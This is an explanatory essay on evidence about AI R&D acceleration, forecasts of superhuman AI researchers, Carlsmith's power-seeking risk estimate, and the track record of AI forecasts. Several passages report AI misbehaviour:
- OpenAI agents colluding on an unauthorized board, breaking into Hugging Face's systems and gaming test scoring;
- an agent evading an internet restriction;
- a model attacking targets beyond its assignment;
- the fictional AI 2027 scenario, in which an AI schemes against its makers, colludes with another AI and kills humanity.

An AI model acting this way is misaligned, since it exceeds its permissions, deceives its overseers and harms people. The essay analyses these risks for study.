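Much of the evidence for a steady acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and no other change. Voss cites a similar point from Marcus about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on the Epoch index but stayed on the existing trend. The unreleased models make the one-jump explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

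METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure how much AI contributed. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra calculated. But the figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and an individual's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

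Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and growth could slow as only the hardest tasks remain.

Humans still direct the work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It saw no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of such limits changed several times during the investigation.

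The public can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to state its main conclusions, which makes its assessment more credible than one by the company. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

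Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when overall progress is about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. In the documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

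### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings surprised the AI Futures Project. Five days after METR published them, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

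They now focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

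| What the method extends or simulates | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Software improvement that feeds on itself, in a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if such feedback occurs |
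| The group's main model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If staff there overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the capability index exaggerates recent progress, that one error will make several of the dates too early.

The February 2027 date has another weakness. To get it, the authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's finding, a small part of their August forecast. They think something in the model was wrong, though they haven't worked out what, and their method would make more sense if the model was basically right and an unlikely case had come true. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller effect in May 2026, the dates moved later.

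The forecasts are also very sensitive to METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI causes 80% of the extra, then AI is making progress about 1.24 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR wouldn't find such a result surprising, but it would remove most of the reason for the change in dates.

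More cautious forecasters still expect rapid progress. The magazine Exame reported in September that a paper by more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

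## What must happen between human-level AI and an existential catastrophe?

An AI that matches human intelligence could exist for years without threatening humanity's survival. To become an existential threat, it would have to plan and act on its own, pursue goals that conflict with what people want, and gain substantial resources. People would also have to fail to notice or stop it before the harm became permanent. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance that all of this happens by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. If there is a 20% chance that powerful enough systems exist by 2030, his original figures imply about a 1.6% chance that such systems exist by then and go on to cause a catastrophe.

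A catastrophe might not require human-level AI. People could use weaker systems to make weapons or attack computer networks, and many smaller harms could add up until society was unable to recover.

### From ability to permanent harm

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could gain from having power over people.

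An AI could have all three properties without being AGI, for example if it were excellent at strategy but poor at teaching or law. A system that answered every question as well as an expert, but never acted on its own, might count as AGI and still lack the planning that Carlsmith's argument requires. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system might behave well only while people were testing it.

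Next, the system's goals would have to conflict with people's. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains two ideas that writers often use to argue that this could happen. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek things such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

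In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an advanced AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over Earth's resources to build more computers. Alpöge says he has now proved the hypothesis with Claude, and no such takeover happened. This shows that a difficult goal alone isn't enough to make an AI dangerous, but it doesn't refute the example, which is about a far more powerful system with nothing to restrain it. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in the systems people actually build.

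A system that seeks power may not get it. Its hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time. Computing power costs money, and research and manufacturing need laboratories and factories that are hard to hide. Carlsmith also notes that an AI could outperform the best individual workers and still lose to large organizations with good technology, including AI systems of their own. But copies of an AI might coordinate much better than people do, and the more factories, vehicles and weapons run automatically, the easier they would be to take over. Many AI systems competing with each other could also leave people with no say, so the danger doesn't require a single AI that rules the world.

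People would probably get some warnings. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might steal money or seize control of infrastructure on a scale that people could still contain. Such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. But these responses take time, and they could also fail if dangerous systems behaved well until they were strong enough to resist correction, or if safe systems cost more or did less, because careful developers would then fall behind reckless ones.

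### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, which let him multiply the probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
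| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability below 100% represents a way people could avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith gives incentives 80% because collections of specialized tools might do most of the work, so nobody would need systems that plan and understand power. He found it especially hard to judge how much harder safe systems would be to build than unsafe ones. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training systems strongly against it, but some systems might learn to hide it instead. He gives disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the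 end of human control.

Given these figures, knowing when powerful AI will arrive does little to predict whether it will become a threat. If someone who accepts them became certain that powerful AI is coming, the first step would rise from 65% to 100%, but the total would rise only from about 5% to 8%. People who expect AGI soon but differ on the risk must therefore disagree mostly about the later steps.

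The total is also very sensitive to the figures for those steps. Raising the 40%, 65% and 40% in the middle of the table to 50%, 81% and 50% would double it to 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the figures for the individual steps, so readers can't tell which steps he had become more worried about.

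### What happens if the deadline is 2030

If the first step had a 20% probability, for example, and the others stayed the same, the total would be about 1.6%. That 20% is slightly higher than the chance of HLMI by 2030 in the AI Impacts survey, but the systems Carlsmith describes would be easier to build than HLMI because they need to excel at only some tasks. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone slows development, would presumably give the first step a much higher probability. At 65%, the total would be 5% again.

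Much of the 1.6% should be the chance of a catastrophe after 2030, because Carlsmith's later steps have until 2070 to happen. An AI that arrived in 2035 would have 35 years to do a trillion dollars of damage and then escape all attempts to stop it, but one that arrived in 2029 would have less than two years to do the same by the end of 2030.

A shorter deadline could also make the later steps more likely to happen eventually. Researchers would have less time to learn how to build safe systems, and governments would see fewer warnings. Carlsmith writes that if AI improves very rapidly, the world will have less time to gain experience with failures and correct them. A company's lead of a few months would also be a much larger advantage.

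These effects might roughly cancel out. Suppose the rush raises the 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60%. The chance that AI arrives by 2030 and eventually causes a catastrophe becomes 4.4%. If a quarter of those catastrophes happen by the end of 2030, the chance by that date is 1.1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anyone estimating the risk by 2030 has to reconsider almost every step, as well as the arrival date.

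### Is it a mistake to multiply the steps?

Dividing an event into enough steps can make it seem unlikely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Forecasters may be reluctant to give any step 99%, so each step they add tends to lower the overall estimate, even if that step is almost certain.

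Carlsmith raises this problem himself, along with two others. First, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the world would have ignored or mishandled many warnings, and it would probably be worse at preventing disempowerment than today's world. Someone who pictures today's governments responding to the crisis will give too low a probability. Second, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps didn't. For example, somebody without a strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He therefore calls the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

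To check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer, Carlsmith reduced them to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he already knew his six-step answer and admits he was used to thinking in those terms. But if a catastrophe does require several things to go wrong, a forecaster who estimates the risk in one go, without listing them, may forget how many there are.

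### What 2026 has shown about the steps

The best-known evidence is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyber attacks, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

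The agents planned, cooperated and gained access to resources nobody had given them, all parts of the path Carlsmith describes. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That fits Christiano's concern that agents will learn to pursue high scores by any means, but learning how a test is scored is very different from seeking lasting power over people.

After the attack, people also corrected the failure, though not immediately. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. These measures didn't prevent a similar failure on 20 September, ten weeks after the attack, when another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust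 of India. The company then paused more of its work.

Developers mostly rate what a model could help someone do. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber attacks, the highest level in its safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies were rating their own products, and neither rating estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe.

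The UK's AI Security Institute gathered more direct evidence about behaviour by testing Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. This suggests that more capable models don't automatically become better at staying within limits. But the test was a simulation, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

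### Disasters that don't need human-level AI

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Grey and Segerie argue that one determined person with AI might be able to do what used to require a team of experts and a lot of money. The AI would only need to be good at one dangerous thing and available to somebody who wanted to misuse it, so it could lack goals of its own and be unable to do most jobs.

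Biological weapons are the most worrying case, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it. A cyber attack could shut down a country's banks or electricity, and the resulting shortages could kill people, but engineers can usually repair computers and power lines. Either kind of attack would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered, and Grey and Segerie mention research suggesting that permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

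Misuse is therefore much more likely to kill millions than to end humanity's future. Misuse also makes AGI dates a less useful guide to danger, because attackers don't have to wait for AGI. A society recovering from a major attack might also be less able to control more powerful AI when it arrived.

### A catastrophe without a decisive moment

Most of these scenarios lead to one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the decisive view of existential risk. She contrasts it with the accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

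In her account, the harms that build up include false information, manipulation, mass surveillance, cyber attacks and job losses, which people usually discuss separately from extinction. A country might cope with any one of these. But suppose false information has destroyed trust in the government, automation has put millions of people out of work, and banks depend on AI systems that few employees understand. A financial crisis that the country would once have survived might now spread to its food supply and its politics, and each failure would make the others harder to repair.

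Kasirzadeh challenges the usual distinction between existential and social risks. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru are not existentially serious in the way his are. On the accumulative view, the harms Gebru worries about could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

This route is the hardest to put a date on. By 2030, AI might already have weakened society so much that a collapse was unavoidable, and nobody would know. If the collapse came in 2045, any surviving historians might disagree about when it became unavoidable and how much AI had to do with it. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds that the harms would have to cross.

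It is also unclear why the damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic collapses, often within a few generations. The accumulative view is more convincing if AI also prevents recovery, for example by giving a small group permanent control or leaving everyone dependent on systems that people can no longer run.

### The story in *AI 2027*

One of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most explicit account of how AI could cause human extinction by 2030. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, using trends, expert advice and about 25 role-playing exercises.

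In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast as one. Agent-4's training rewarded it for completing tasks and seeming honest, so its goals differ from the ones its makers wrote down. It secretly plans to build a successor that will serve its own goals.

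Researchers notice signs of this and circulate a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the press. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

The successor, Agent-5, advises politicians and generals, who find it so useful that they give it more and more freedom. In 2028 it manages new factories that produce robots and weapons. The Chinese and American systems secretly agree to cooperate against humans, and in 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which a single AI replaces both. By 2030 robots can run the economy without people. The AI decides people are in the way of its expansion and kills them in mid-2030.

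All of Carlsmith's steps happen in this story, in little more than three years. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, so the existential catastrophe, the loss of that control, comes about two and a half years before the extinction. The AI waits partly because it still needs people. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could act against humans as early as 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

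The authors did not claim that this would probably happen by 2030. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. They considered their forecast much less reliable after 2026, and thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In the scenario's other ending, which begins from the same vote, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

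When the group moved its dates later at the end of that year, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the update gave no date for the destruction of humanity. The group's dates for AI research by AI have since moved back close to those in the story. But a forecast that AI will match the best researchers in 2027 doesn't predict how a committee would vote or whether generals would hand over their weapons.

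*AI 2027* is so detailed that its scenario can also seem more probable than it is. Each added event makes the whole sequence less likely, even if it makes the sequence easier to imagine. The scenario is good evidence that the steps could fit into a few years without violating any obvious physical or political constraint, but much weaker evidence that they will.

### Would slow adoption prevent it?

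The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such stories leave out most of what makes technological change slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were never treated as a separate species. They call AI normal because they think people and institutions will decide how quickly it spreads and what it may do.

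*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a new method from the development of useful products and from their gradual adoption. In a presentation of the paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, because testing a model doesn't reveal whether anything built with it will be useful. A language model might do very well on a bar exam years before a law firm trusts it to handle a case alone.

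The two authors studied about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models are hard to test for every situation, and mistakes can be serious. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The authors also point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing.

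If they are right, the people who run hospitals, banks and armies would adopt AI slowly and restrict what it could do, so it could not quickly gain control of those institutions, and society would have time to notice failures. They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, and think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their view is not an argument against laws on existing problems such as deepfakes and job losses.

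*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. That figure doesn't show how much the doctors relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the public, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

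The AI Futures Project's stronger reply is that only a few adopters matter, which in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their newest models internally, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't stop them from automating their own research. The group also doubts that AI must take decades to learn to drive, since teenagers learn in months, and it expects AI to get better at learning from little experience.

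Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will gradually do more of the research without a sudden takeoff, and that its benefits and risks come mainly from its use rather than its development. The Hugging Face attack fits the second claim poorly, because the agents did the damage during a test, before their release as a product. But it supports their case for resilience, since Hugging Face was an outside company and had to detect the attack itself.

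*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by the blogger oliviahelens, objects instead that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they need not stay similar to those of earlier technologies. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but she considers this the wrong question to ask about what AI might do to humanity. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. That could support either side, because people may hesitate to adopt something they don't understand but will also find it harder to predict how it will fail.

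Slow adoption would do more to delay extinction than to delay a loss of control. The AI in *AI 2027* needs people until robots have taken over much of the economy, and building factories, mines and power plants takes time even if everybody cooperates. A delay at this stage would push extinction well past 2030. But the loss of control at the end of 2027 requires only that one company and a few officials come to depend on a system they don't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of it by then.

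## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Several famous researchers predicted human-level AI by dates that passed decades ago. In recent years, forecasters predicting results on specific tests have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, although *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. These results are weak evidence about who is right about extinction.

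### Famous dates that passed

In 1950 Turing expected machines to pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000 (Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, 2012). The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, or by 1985. I. J. Good wrote the same year that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more probably than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. Good's wording allowed for almost even odds of being wrong, so his miss is a less serious error than Simon's.

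In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the mistaken forecast may not have been his.

Hans Moravec's main deadline hasn't arrived, though he often appears in lists of failed forecasters. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, or by 2038. He also thought a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power by 2010. Computers reached the speed he had in mind by then, but nobody knew how to make them think like people.

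### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Many others can be studied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and lists 19 surveys on the subject, the earliest from 1972.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by 50 years. More than a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed had also clustered at about 16 to 25 years ahead.

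One cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but late enough that nobody will hold them to the forecast. If that were the only reason, the predicted wait would stay about the same from one decade to the next. In the AI Impacts surveys, it has shrunk by more than half since 2016, to 18 years. But 18 years is still within the range that the cynical explanation would predict, so the surveys don't rule it out.

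Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', with 34% of the experts' dates and 39% of the non-experts' in the 16-to-25-year range. This became their best-known result. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong produced new figures for four groups.

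| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for that range in every group except "other people". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated the original result nine years after it was corrected, as a reason for caution about timelines.

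Many people also suspect that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would typically predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted waiting time in the same data, so older people expected AI barely any sooner than younger ones.

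Even without the mistaken comparison, there are good reasons to doubt experts' dates. People get good at predicting when they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can predict progress that depends on hard work and money much better than progress that depends on a new idea. Many forecasters worked out when computers would be as fast as brains and assumed that no new ideas would be needed.

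They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a discovery that nobody could sensibly date, and guessed from the problem's age that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. If Alpöge's proof with Claude is correct, the problem was solved 14 years later, still far sooner than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected.

### Forecasts that were too slow

AI Impacts' first survey also asked about easier tasks, partly so that people could later check how reliable the experts were. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the experts expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots were doing this by 2023.

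Forecasters did no better over shorter periods. In 2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that go up to postgraduate level. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the scores a year later were far above what most of them had thought likely. AI experts' informal predictions had also been too low.

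The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a larger test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
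| The score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, and if they never did, the forecaster would be setting low probabilities too high. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they aren't independent mistakes. The same improvement in language models raised all these scores, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong about every one.

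Although the participants underestimated progress in AI, they expected climate technology to develop much faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Progress in both technologies depended on companies building expensive equipment. A company can improve a language model without first building plants of this kind, which may be part of the reason the errors went in opposite directions.

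Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. This mildly supports trend-based forecasts of AI, but many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

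Even people who expect rapid progress have been surprised. In a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers the post remarkably accurate, though he isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Two of the errors he lists were events that came early. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024. A predicted rise in AI propaganda failed to appear. More recently, METR staff found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

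### A year of mixed results

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most of the 421 participants had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If enthusiasm or fear makes people exaggerate, this group should have overestimated almost everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

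| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
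| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during the year, which it did. Some of them had doubted that AI could help a beginner make such a weapon.

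The miss on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the test as much as the models' abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems its models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that reject correct answers. A forecaster could have judged the models' ability correctly and still predicted too high a score.

The largest errors were in the forecasts of revenue and public attention. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple, and the public paid much less attention than they predicted. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure the forecast would still have been about $19 billion at most. Such errors matter for forecasts of catastrophe, which depend heavily on how companies, governments and the public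 behave.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

*AI 2027* was fiction, but it included enough numbers to be scored like a forecast. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its schedule was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and concludes that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value passed $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals,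 while AI Futures Project put the real lead at two months or less.

The forecasters got 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The forecasters' grade for METR's time horizons is either 66% or 104%, depending on whether it is based on the graph they first published, which contained an error, or the corrected version, which rose more slowly.

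In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, that advance would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. A forecast of a close date can therefore be wrong about the speed by a third and miss by only a year or two, whereas Simon was wrong by at least four decades.

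By August the AI Futures Project had raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including an inaccurate one for SWE-bench Verified. The group also admitted to several misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. The companies' security was worse in some respects than in the scenario. The largest error was in public concern, which had hardly risen in the survey the group used.

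Three months later, the scenario no longer looked too fast on every measure. In February, Lifland and colleagues had graded AI's speedup of AI research as behind the scenario's schedule. They now calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup is five months ahead of schedule.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the timeline in *AI 2027* is still much too fast. He uses OpenAI's data on the work its staff actually give to AI, which show that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest. Like METR, Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. His objection would be stronger with similar data from Anthropic, which hasn't released any. METR's evidence of acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, so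 the two findings may partly describe different companies.

The AI Futures Project is grading its own forecasts. Kurzweil did the same, and gave himself far higher marks than Armstrong's volunteers gave him. The AI Futures Project has published its spreadsheet and reported unflattering results, which makes its grade easier to trust, but an independent assessment would be better.

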